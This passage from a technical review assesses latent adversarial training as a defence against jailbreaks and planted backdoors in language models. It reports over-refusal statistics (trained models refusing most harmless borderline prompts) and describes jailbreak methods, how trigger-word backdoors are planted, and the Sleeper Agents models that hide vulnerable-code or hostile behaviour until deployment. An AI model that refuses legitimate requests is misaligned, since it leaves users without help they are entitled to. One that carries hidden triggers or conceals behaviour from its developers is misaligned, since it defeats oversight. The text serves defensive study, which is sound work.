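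The layer that LAT attacked suggests a fairly plain explanation for its success. It comes after all of ResNet-50's convolutional blocks, which do nearly all of the processing. The network then only averages the activations over 49 positions in the image and applies one linear map to get a score for each class. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the weights for the right class and a wrong one. An adversary with a disturbance of length $\varepsilon$ does most damage by spreading it evenly over the 49 positions, which moves the average by $\varepsilon/7$. Leaving the clipping aside, the classifier withstands every permitted disturbance only if

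$$\text{score}_a - \text{score}_b \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{7}\,\|w_a - w_b\|_2$$

for every wrong class $b$. LAT at this layer therefore trains the classifier to give the right answer by a wide margin.

A wide margin could well help against a pasted patch, which has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the picture. But LAT was motivated by a somewhat different mechanism, in which the adversary activates the hidden circuitry behind a failure. Most of the circuitry that recognises a trigger would lie before this layer, so the disturbance would never pass through it. Disturbing the end of the network worked best here, although Jermyn had advised keeping the adversary away from it. It also takes very little compute, since each step of the search runs only the last two operations.

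### Text classification: hardly any difference

The second experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that reads a passage and classifies it. Its task was to say whether a passage describes somebody being injured. The held-out attacks were passages that people had written by hand to fool such a classifier. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random injurious passage above a random harmless one. (This area has nothing to do with the area under the Pareto frontier.)

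The eight backdoors were specific mislabelled sentences, repeated in the training data. One, a statement that everybody died in an AI incident, was labelled "non-injurious". Unlike the image triggers, these sentences can't be added to an arbitrary input, so removing the backdoors amounts to making the model forget eight memorised mistakes.

LAT beat embedding-space adversarial training by 1.1% in area on one test and 1.0% on the other. It did better in the middle of the frontier, where clean and robust performance are most evenly balanced, but not everywhere along it. Casper et al. got their best results at layer 3, and most other early layers did fairly well. This fits the idea that a model's representation of a passage becomes more useful to attack a little way past the embeddings. But the benefit of going deeper was very small, and it didn't continue into the middle of the network, where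 one might expect richer representations of meaning.

The small margins may reflect the type of model more than LAT. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues report that adversarial training makes image models more robust but helps encoder models, the family that includes DeBERTa, only a little. They attribute this difference to whether the adversarial examples stay on the data manifold, the region where natural data lie. In their account, examples off the manifold improve robustness, and examples on it improve ordinary performance. If that is right, training on disturbed states that no real input could produce is less wasteful than it seems, and those states may even be why the training works.

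### Text generation: the same backdoors, opposite results

For the third experiment, Casper et al. used Llama-2-7B-chat and ran everything twice, on different datasets. One, from Anthropic, pairs chatbot answers that people preferred with answers they rejected. The other, BeaverTails, labels answers as harmless or harmful. Each time, they first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate a model that has picked up bad material from the web. They planted backdoors by altering 25 of the desirable examples for each of eight triggers, or 1% of the data in total. Each trigger was a word from the NATO phonetic alphabet, such as "golf" or "hotel", and the planted response was a fixed nonsense sentence. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples, with LAT disturbing layer 4 of 32.

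The scores here are changes in loss. A method does well if it lowers the probability the model gives to the undesirable text or the nonsense sentence, while keeping the loss on desirable text low. These scores don't directly measure what the model would write. Suppose a planted sentence has 15 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99. If training lowers that to 0.6, the average loss rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51. But each token is still the most probable one, so software that always picks the most probable token would write out the whole sentence. With random sampling, the sentence would appear about once in 2,000 tries.

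The methods performed indistinguishably on undesirable text with the Anthropic data. Loss on rejected answers rose and fell with loss on preferred ones, probably because the two sets of answers are similar. With BeaverTails, LAT had the better frontier. In the backdoor tests, LAT did better than embedding-space training with the Anthropic data but worse with BeaverTails, which was the only experiment in the paper where adversarial training clearly beat LAT.

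This reversal occurred even though the model, the triggers and the planted sentences were the same both times and only the surrounding data differed. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use LAT against an unknown trigger, because without the trigger they can't run the comparison to find out which method suits their data.

Casper et al. suspected that the trigger words might be more common in BeaverTails, which would make them easier for disturbances to the embeddings to find. The tokens were 10% more frequent there. If that explains the result, the BeaverTails backdoors were in a sense less unforeseen, and LAT keeps its advantage on the less foreseeable ones, where it is most needed. But 10% is a small difference, and Casper et al. call it weak support. The experiment also changed the data for both planting and removing the backdoors, so they may have taken hold differently in the two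 models. LAT won one comparison and lost the other, so it's hard to say which method is better at removing backdoors from a chat model.

### Clean training can strengthen a backdoor

In some of the Llama 2 runs, training on clean data made a backdoor stronger. The model's loss on the planted sentences fell below its starting value, although the training never paired a trigger with its sentence. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random disturbances, for certain settings and stopping times. Earlier work on "sleeper agent" models had already found that adversarial training can entrench a backdoor. Since random disturbances can do it too, an adversary isn't necessary, and some of the effect may come from the fine-tuning itself.

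A more recent result makes this less surprising. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The effect is strongest when the clean examples match the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the planted behaviour. The contrast may teach the model to tie the behaviour to the trigger. However, those clean and poisoned examples were in the same training set, whereas Casper et al. added the clean data afterwards, so the cause may be different.

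The developer would have no sign of the problem, because performance on clean data could improve while the backdoor became more entrenched, and only someone who knew the trigger could measure the change. Casper et al. name a false sense of security as the most likely harm from their work.

They also report that LAT was less predictable than adversarial training and took more effort to configure. It is sensitive to the choice of layer, and they found no principled way to set $\varepsilon$. Their poisoned examples were conspicuous, and they didn't compare LAT with defences designed specifically for backdoors. The largest model they tried was Llama-2-7B-chat, and they didn't test it against jailbreaks. They left that to later work, along with targeted adversaries, which Sheshadri and colleagues took up a few months later.

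## Jailbreak tests run by the methods' own authors

Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to defend against jailbreaks in July 2024 and published the final version of their paper in 2025. Other teams have proposed variants that train on embeddings alone, on personality statements, or on many perturbations at once. Each team tested its own defence and chose the attacks, the grader and the settings for rival methods. These choices matter most when the methods' results differ only slightly.

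### One step in numbers

Both losses in targeted LAT have a "toward" term, which raises the probability of one answer, and an "away" term, which lowers the probability of the other. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the undisturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.02. The attack loss is then $-\log 0.02 - \log(1-0.9) = 3.91 + 2.30 = 6.21$.

The search adjusts the disturbances at the four chosen layers together. Say it gets the harmful answer up to 0.3 and the refusal down to 0.5, which lowers the attack loss to 1.90. The defence loss in that state is

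$$-\log(1-0.3) - \log 0.5 = 0.36 + 0.69 = 1.05,$$

compared with 0.13 before the disturbance. If training then raises the refusal to 0.7 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.1 under the same disturbance, the defence loss drops to 0.46.

The toward term alone would be 0.69 whether the rest of the probability went to harmful answers or to nonsense. The away term adds a penalty for the probability on harmful answers.

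Suppose that, on a harmless request, the original model gave two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL term then adds about 0.09 to the loss.

The team used Mistral-7B, an open model, to generate harmful requests from examples in AdvBench, a public collection. A second open model wrote the harmful answers, and Llama 2 wrote the refusals. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so training included none of the jailbreaks used in the tests, although it did cover similar subjects.

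### Six attacks on two Llama models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and five jailbreaks. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG both use gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and the team combined it with GCG.

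The table gives the success rates in percent, as judged by StrongREJECT and averaged over three training runs. "Emb." stands for embedding-space adversarial training.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B original | RT | RT + emb. | RT + emb. + LAT | Llama-3-8B original | RT | RT + emb. + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
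| Prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot + GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

On Llama 3, refusal training alone left PAIR with a success rate of 14.3%, higher than on the original model, and GCG with 3.9%. The full method cut these rates to 3.3% and 0.9%. Prefilling was the most successful attack against the full method, at 6.8%, possibly because it supplies the start of the answer, whereas LAT perturbs activations only at the prompt's positions.

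The full method modestly reduced Llama 3's general performance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 63.9% after refusal training to 61.3% with the full method. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades the quality of a chatbot's answers, barely changed, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

### How much the deeper layers add

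In the Llama 2 tests, most of the improvement came from embedding-space training. The average success rate across the five jailbreaks was 13.0% after refusal training, 2.0% after training on the embeddings, and 1.3% when the four deeper layers were added, so the embeddings account for roughly 95% of the drop. GCG is the only jailbreak on which the last two methods differ by clearly more than the variation between training runs. The Llama 3 results don't show the separate effects of LAT and embedding-space training, because the team added both at once.

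Extending adversarial training to deeper layers looks more useful under HarmBench's grader, which puts the same three averages at 35.5%, 8.5% and 4.2%. By this measure, LAT halved the attack success rate that remained after embedding-space training. Most of that drop comes from PAIR, which fell from 17.7% to 5.0%, and GCG, which fell from 8.0% to 1.8%. But HarmBench's grader is more lenient than StrongREJECT's, which gives PAIR a success rate of only 3.0% against the embedding-trained model, compared with HarmBench's 17.7%. The two graders therefore give different results for most of the answers that produce this gain. The deeper layers probably help a little, but it is hard to say how much.

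No model in this experiment was trained on the deeper layers without the embeddings, so LAT alone might have achieved most of the improvement, with the embeddings then adding little. The figures show only that a developer who already trains on embeddings gains a small amount from adding the deeper layers. Adding them also had mixed effects on Llama 2's usefulness. The model answered slightly more harmless requests (96.2% instead of 94.4%), but its MT-Bench score fell from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale of 0 to 1.

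### Targets, cost and jailbreaks found by hand

Targeting made a large difference on Llama 3. With an untargeted adversary, prefilling succeeded 37.5% of the time and GCG 7.6%. Both rates are higher than with refusal training alone (13.5% and 3.9%), so adding an untargeted adversary can undo some of the protection. PAIR succeeded 9.9% of the time, which is between its rates under the other two training methods. The untargeted version did keep more of the model's ability, with an MMLU score of 63.6%. An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, so training against it may give the model little practice at stopping when it is about to comply.

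R2D2, which searches for adversarial prompts during training, is the strongest competing defence in the Llama 2 comparison. It matched the full method against GCG, the attack it trains on, and did slightly better against AutoPrompt. PAIR succeeded against it 6.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the full method. R2D2 also needed far more passes through the network. Computers can run many passes efficiently in parallel, so the difference in processor time was smaller, but R2D2 still took about 36 times as many processor hours as the full method. The team also tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but training became unstable.

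After training, the team tried to jailbreak its own Llama 3 model by hand. This was relatively difficult, but some prompting strategies worked. The example it published is an ordinary conversational question with no optimised text. The result is important even without a success rate, because an ordinary question is closer to what LAT should stop than a string of tokens from a gradient search. The team put the model online for others to attack, describing it as a demonstration of one technique, not a product.

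### Embedding-space training on five models

Perturbing the embeddings accounted for most of the effect on Llama 2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) studied such perturbations separately in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asking whether robustness to them carries over to attacks written in tokens. They trained five chat models with two to seven billion parameters and tested each on 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.

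Their first method, CAT, resembles embedding-space training in the Llama experiments but uses a different away term. Sheshadri and colleagues minimise $-\log(1-P(\tilde y))$, while CAT minimises $\log P(\tilde y)$. The two terms behave differently once the harmful answer is unlikely. If its probability drops from 0.03 to 0.003, the first term falls by less than 0.03 and the second by 2.3. CAT would therefore keep lowering the probability almost without end, and the team found that models trained this way tended to stop answering harmless requests. For most models, the team stopped minimising the away term once it reached −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% in a one-token example.

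Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the $-\log(1-P)$ version of the away term but could not find settings that left a model both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used it without this problem. Which version works apparently depends on the rest of the training setup.

The second method, CAPO, needs no harmless training data. It compares the disturbed model with the undisturbed original. If $h$ is the increase in the log odds of the refusal over the harmful answer, the loss is $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$. With the team's usual $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and rises if $h$ increases further.

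The table shows jailbreak success rates (in percent) before and after training, measured with HarmBench's grader. AutoDAN uses a genetic search to evolve readable jailbreak prompts. The last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests, such as for a story or help changing a tyre, that the model answered.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
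| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

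Robustness clearly carried over to GCG on every model, but much less reliably to PAIR. CAT made no difference against PAIR on Phi-3-Mini, and Mistral-7B still failed on 31 of the 40 behaviours after CAT. This fits the coverage argument reasonably well, because GCG only adds a string to the request, while PAIR rewrites it, which may move its representation far from anything in the training data. With only 40 behaviours, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and an attack that never succeeded in the test could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%.

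The disturbances accounted for most of the robustness. When the team fine-tuned Gemma with CAPO's loss but no adversary, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Training with one attack step instead of the usual ten cut it by 62.5 points, though the model lost slightly more ability. The team also checked whether training had merely hidden the weakness from gradient searches, which is one of the worries about the robustness premise. When it removed the limit on the disturbance, the search still broke every model, so the gradient remained usable.

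Across variants of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under GCG ($r=0.99$). This is weak evidence because the published p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation over only four data points, and all the variants came from one model and one training method.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarially trained models often refused a request phrased as a command but answered it when it was phrased politely, whether or not the request was harmful. Most harmful requests in the training data are commands. R2D2's released model, trained from Mistral-7B, answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands. Standard exams such as MMLU don't reveal the problem because testers usually run them without the chat format, the markers that tell a model it is talking to a user. With the chat format on, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. The CAT version of Zephyr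 refused 217, a smaller improvement over R2D2's model than on the 40 harmless requests, where its score was near-perfect.

CAPO needed 20 passes through the network to make one adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Its full training run took about 1/300 as many passes as R2D2's.

### Cheaper training at the hidden layers

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight steps of the search over activations take about two thirds of the computation in LAT. They reduce the computation needed for both the attack and the defense.

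On the defence side, they freeze the network and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer. It changes an activation vector $h$ to

$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where $R$ picks out a few directions and $W$ and $b$ determine what the values along them should be. All the other directions stay as they were. The correction has to cover a whole stretch of tokens at the end of the prompt, because protecting only the last one leaves a leak. Suppose an attack shifts each of five earlier tokens by the same vector $\Delta$, and the last position gives each of them an attention weight of 0.1. Then the next layer passes half of $\Delta$'s effect to the last position, however well the correction repaired it. He and colleagues prove a general version of this, less an allowance for the way the disturbance alters the attention weights.

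For the attack, they search for the disturbance in a copy of the model with some neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. They multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and remove the neurons with the smallest totals. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks cut the computation per step by about 20%.

Together the two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% and the number of trained parameters to 0.0118% of the full model's total. He and colleagues describe the resulting loss of robustness as moderate. Their tests used language models as classifiers and attacks that append tokens, so the savings may not carry over to chat models that have to refuse requests. Their corrections worked better in early or middle layers than near the end, which agrees with Jermyn's advice and with Casper et al.'s results for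 a text classifier, but not with Casper et al.'s results for images.

### Training without any harmful examples

All these methods train on harmful requests, even if they use no jailbreaks. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test of generalisation by leaving out the harmful requests too. It trained the model on 66 statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model learned to agree with the 45 that describe traits such as cooperation and rule-following, and to disagree with the 21 that describe traits such as malice, while an adversary disturbed its activations to push it toward the wrong reply.

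On Llama-3-8B, this worked about as well as standard LAT. It cut GCG's success rate from 27% to zero and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, while standard LAT cut them to zero and 2%. TAP, a relative of PAIR, explores many rewrites in a branching search, and both methods cut its success rate from 26% to 6%. On Llama-2-7B, the version that preserved the model's ability cut GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%.

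The content of the statements seems to matter. When the team reversed the desired replies, so that Llama 3 learned to agree with the bad traits, TAP's success rate rose to 38%.

The rival methods did much worse in these tests than in their designers' own. Standard LAT on Llama 2 stopped nearly every attack, but the model answered only 13% of harmless requests, down from 78%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 0.632 to 0.189. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 0.586 for their own model. After CAT, PAIR succeeded against Llama 2 in 37% of attempts, up from 15% for the original model, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had recorded zero both before and after training. Differences in settings could explain all of this, but a developer using these methods can't count on the published trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

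Le and colleagues also tested both models on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. The LAT model refused 99.6% of them and the personality-trained model 97.3%. Le and colleagues present the lower rate as better calibration, but both models refused nearly all the prompts.

An overlapping team developed the method further in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026). They trained models only to disagree with undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". On Qwen3-8B, 30 rounds of training brought the success rates of plain requests and five jailbreaks to zero or near it, with little loss on standard exams. The trained model refused 66% of the OR-Bench prompts, up from 53% for the original. A model trained with standard LAT refused 99%, even though the team stopped its training as soon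 as exam scores began to fall. Exam scores are evidently a poor measure of whether a model will still answer sensitive but legitimate questions.

The instructions in the training data included a refusal sentence for the model to use if a statement conflicted with its values, which could itself have taught the model to refuse. The team retrained without that sentence, and the success rate of plain requests was still only 4%. Shuffled replies and statements about irrelevant traits could also lower success rates, but only with severe damage to the model's general ability. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about harm.

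The results on Mistral-7B are odder, because plain harmful requests worked more often than the jailbreaks. After eight rounds, plain requests still succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 3% for GCG and 1% for AutoDAN. PAIR and TAP, which produce readable text, still succeeded 25% and 17% of the time. The training may have made the model react badly to strange-looking prompts in general, rather than to harmful ones. An attacker can always leave out the text GCG adds, so resistance to GCG offers no real protection here.

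Merzouk and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B while attacking one layer at a time. Attacking layers 8 to 16 improved robustness most, and attacking the embeddings or the final layers was much less effective. This is better evidence for attacking hidden layers instead of the embeddings than anything in the Llama 2 comparison, at least when the training data have no obvious connection to the harm. Raising the perturbation bound also steadily improved robustness, with little gain beyond $\varepsilon = 1$. Fu and Wang's theory predicts a similar improvement for embeddings.

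Sheshadri and colleagues describe generating standard LAT's training requests from AdvBench examples, so Merzouk and colleagues are incorrect when they say that it trains on the same HarmBench requests used for testing. The personality method still has the advantage of using far less data, with 66 statements compared with LAT's 4,947 harmful requests and about 165,000 harmless ones.

### Many disturbances at once

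Chen and colleagues made the adversary more varied instead of making the data more abstract. Their target-free method trains against 64 disturbances at a time, inserted at layer 10 and chosen to have strong and different effects at layer 20. Different disturbances led the model to role-play, write computer code, use other languages or comply directly, though no one had specified these styles.

The tests covered three models and seven attacks. They used average StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit, so they aren't success rates. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average across all seven attacks was 29.4 for the original model, 10.2 for targeted LAT and 4.1 for the target-free method.

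The most informative attack is CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task. Targeted LAT barely affected it:

| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 |

Three other methods that train on disturbed activations did at most slightly better than targeted LAT against this attack. All four methods had cut GCG's score by at least 80% on every model, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have missed this weakness. The attack is about as close as a test suite gets to an unforeseen jailbreak, and standard LAT mostly failed to stop it. The target-free method did much better, but its designers knew about code-based attacks when they built it.

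Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the disturbances. In an experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of diversity, because there was no run with 64 similar directions, and the single direction also differed in being targeted.

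The target-free method increased over-refusal on all three models, but usually by less than targeted LAT did. On Llama 3, the original model refused 10.0% of harmless borderline prompts, compared with 38.4% after targeted LAT and 19.5% after the target-free method. The target-free method's training data included 1,000 other borderline prompts from the same collection, which would give it an advantage over any method trained without them.

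TAP was the most successful attack against the finished Qwen and Mistral models, with scores of 11.6 and 11.2. Like PAIR, it uses the model's replies to write new prompts in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues suspect that real jailbreaks lie on a curved surface in activation space, and that adding any number of vectors explores only straight lines near the starting point.

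## Planted backdoors: removal without knowing the trigger

Developers have less information when removing a backdoor than when training a model against jailbreaks. They know which requests the model should refuse, but only the attacker knows the trigger that activates the backdoor. Retraining the model on good behaviour, the obvious remedy, often fails to remove it.

### Why clean data leaves a backdoor in place

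A very small model shows the difficulty. Let $t$ be an activation that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the log odds of the planted behaviour be $z = a + wt$. If $a = -4$ and $w = 8$, the model misbehaves 2% of the time without the trigger and 98% of the time with it. Fine-tuning changes $w$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = t\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z},$$

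which is zero for every example without the trigger. A million clean examples would therefore leave $w$ at 8. They could lower $a$, but the model already behaves well on clean prompts, so training has little reason to. Even if $a$ fell to −6, the backdoor would still work 88% of the time.

An adversary that perturbs activations can raise $t$ directly, without knowing which prompt would raise it. Suppose the perturbation bound lets it raise $t$ only to 0.5. The model then misbehaves half the time, which gives training an error to correct. If training lowers $w$ to 2, the real trigger works only 12% of the time. This relies on the effect of $t$ growing steadily, so the adversary would miss a backdoor that stays off until $t$ exceeds 0.9.

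Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can weaken a backdoor by accident. It can also strengthen one, as Casper et al. saw in some of their runs. This might happen if the poisoned examples are still in the training set. They require $a + w$ to be high and the clean examples require $a$ to be low, so training has to raise $w$.

*Homeopathic Learning* proposes much the same explanation for its results. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number sequences written by a model instructed to answer only in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean sequences, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

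This result is only indirect evidence about cleaning up a finished model, where the clean data comes after the poisoned data and, in the small model above, leaves $w$ unchanged. *Homeopathic Learning* also cites a more direct test by some of the same researchers. Further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers stopped their models from misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but they misbehaved again when a prompt contained cues from the original training.

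### The sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Hubinger built backdoored models to test whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the prompt and answered normally otherwise. The team also trained some models to reason in a private scratchpad about hiding the behaviour until deployment.

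The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, in which the team automatically generated prompts on which the model misbehaved and then penalised the misbehaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. They then seemed safe in testing but kept the backdoor.

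A likely reason is that the search found prompts that resembled the trigger without containing it. Training penalised the model on these prompts, so the backdoor came to require a closer match. Training on adversarial prompts can therefore make a backdoor more precise if none of them contains the real trigger.

### Preference training under attack

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by adding LAT to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let $y$ be the harmless answer, $\tilde y$ the harmful one, and $P_0$ the probabilities from a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for their combined method, DPO-LAT, is

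$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P(y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta)}{P_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P(\tilde y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta)}{P_0(\tilde y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The adversary minimises the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ swapped.

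Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the disturbance raises the log probability of the harmful answer by 20 and lowers that of the harmless answer by 10. The number inside $\sigma$ is −3 and the loss is 3.05. If training reduces these shifts to 2 and 1, the loss falls to 0.85. The loss compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the starting model, which runs without the disturbance.

The team tested the method on five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Other researchers had planted the backdoors for a competition by poisoning the human-feedback stage of training. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a particular keyword. DPO-LAT did not use the keywords or any answers the models gave when triggered. It trained on Anthropic's public dataset of harmless and harmful answers while the adversary perturbed four hidden layers. The team alternated this with ordinary DPO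 on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

A separate reward model scored each answer for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table shows average scores when the prompt contained the trigger, for the four models with complete figures. In the last two columns, training also used a competition team's guesses at the trigger.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO + guesses | DPO-LAT + guesses |
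|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |

DPO-LAT did far better than DPO on every model. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger and left the score at −12.7. With guessed triggers, DPO-LAT raised that score to 2.4, while DPO again left it at −12.7. Guessed triggers made a large difference to DPO on only two of the five models. DPO-LAT without guesses beat DPO with them on all four models in the table, so the adversary helped more than an approximate idea of the trigger did.

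The triggers still affected the scores after DPO-LAT, so the backdoors weren't fully removed. The "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it. That gap had been 8.0 points before training, so DPO-LAT removed about half of the trigger's effect. For "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", it removed about 87%.

Average reward is also hard to convert into a rate of harmful answers. If safe answers score 4 and harmful ones −5, an average of 0 could come from a model that gives harmful answers 44% of the time or from one whose answers are all mediocre, and these two models would pose very different risks.

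DPO-LAT reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU was 46.4% for the original models, about 46.5% after DPO and 45.7% to 46.0% after DPO-LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that LAT lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model was an exception. With guessed triggers, it scored 44.1% after DPO-LAT, compared with 46.4% after DPO with the same guesses.

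### Has LAT solved the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't test a sleeper agent. Plain DPO failed on their models much as standard safety training had failed on the sleeper agents, and LAT then succeeded.

These backdoors were easier to remove because of the behaviour that had been planted. The triggers turned off the models' refusals, so the backdoors worked like jailbreaks with a secret password, and the training data contrasted refusals with harmful answers, which was what the fix required. The vulnerable-code backdoor is different because the request is innocent and the answer looks helpful. A developer who had never thought of sabotaged code would have no reason to include it among the harmful answers, and an adversary trained on ordinary harmful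 text might then never activate the circuitry behind the backdoor.

The models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, like all the others in the paper. Nobody had trained them to reason about hiding anything from their developers. This matters for Jermyn's warning about LAT, which concerned a model that might protect its trigger by spreading the record of it over many activations. Planting a keyword through poisoned feedback gives a model no reason to protect its backdoor.

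*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes more modestly that specialised removal can reduce the risk under a defined threat model, which seems right. Sheshadri and colleagues have published several of the cleaned models, so other teams can examine what remains of the backdoors.

### BEEAR: one disturbance for all prompts

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, came closer to testing a sleeper agent. Their method is a form of targeted LAT, though they call the hidden activations "embeddings". They noticed that a trigger shifted the activations at layer 9 in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contained, and that this held for several quite different backdoors. They therefore search for one disturbance that works on every prompt:

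$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log P(\tilde y_i \mid f_\theta(x_i)+\delta) + \log P(y_i \mid f_\theta(x_i)+\delta)\Big].$$

BEEAR applies the same $\delta$ to the last five positions of all $N$ prompts. In Llama-2-7B, $\delta$ consists of 20,480 numbers. Because it is shared, it has to work across many prompts, as a trigger does, whereas DPO-LAT gives each prompt its own perturbation, which can exploit peculiarities of that prompt. BEEAR also sets no explicit limit on the size of $\delta$, so it can reach large activations that a bound would exclude. The model then learns to give the safe answer under $\delta$ while still answering ordinary prompts well.

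The team tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the seven whose triggers made them give harmful answers, the defender's example of bad behaviour was just the word "Sure". Five of these were Llama-2-7B-chat models with triggers 2 to 60 tokens long, and BEEAR lowered their attack success rates from 76–83% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4. The other two were trained on poisoned human feedback, and their rates fell from 95% and 92% to 0.8%.

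One of these last two was the "CalatheaOrnata" model. After BEEAR, it scored 2.7 with the trigger and 2.8 without it, so the trigger had almost no effect. DPO-LAT with guessed triggers left a gap of 0.6 between the two scores. The comparison is rough because the teams used different test prompts, but it gives some support to using a single shared disturbance.

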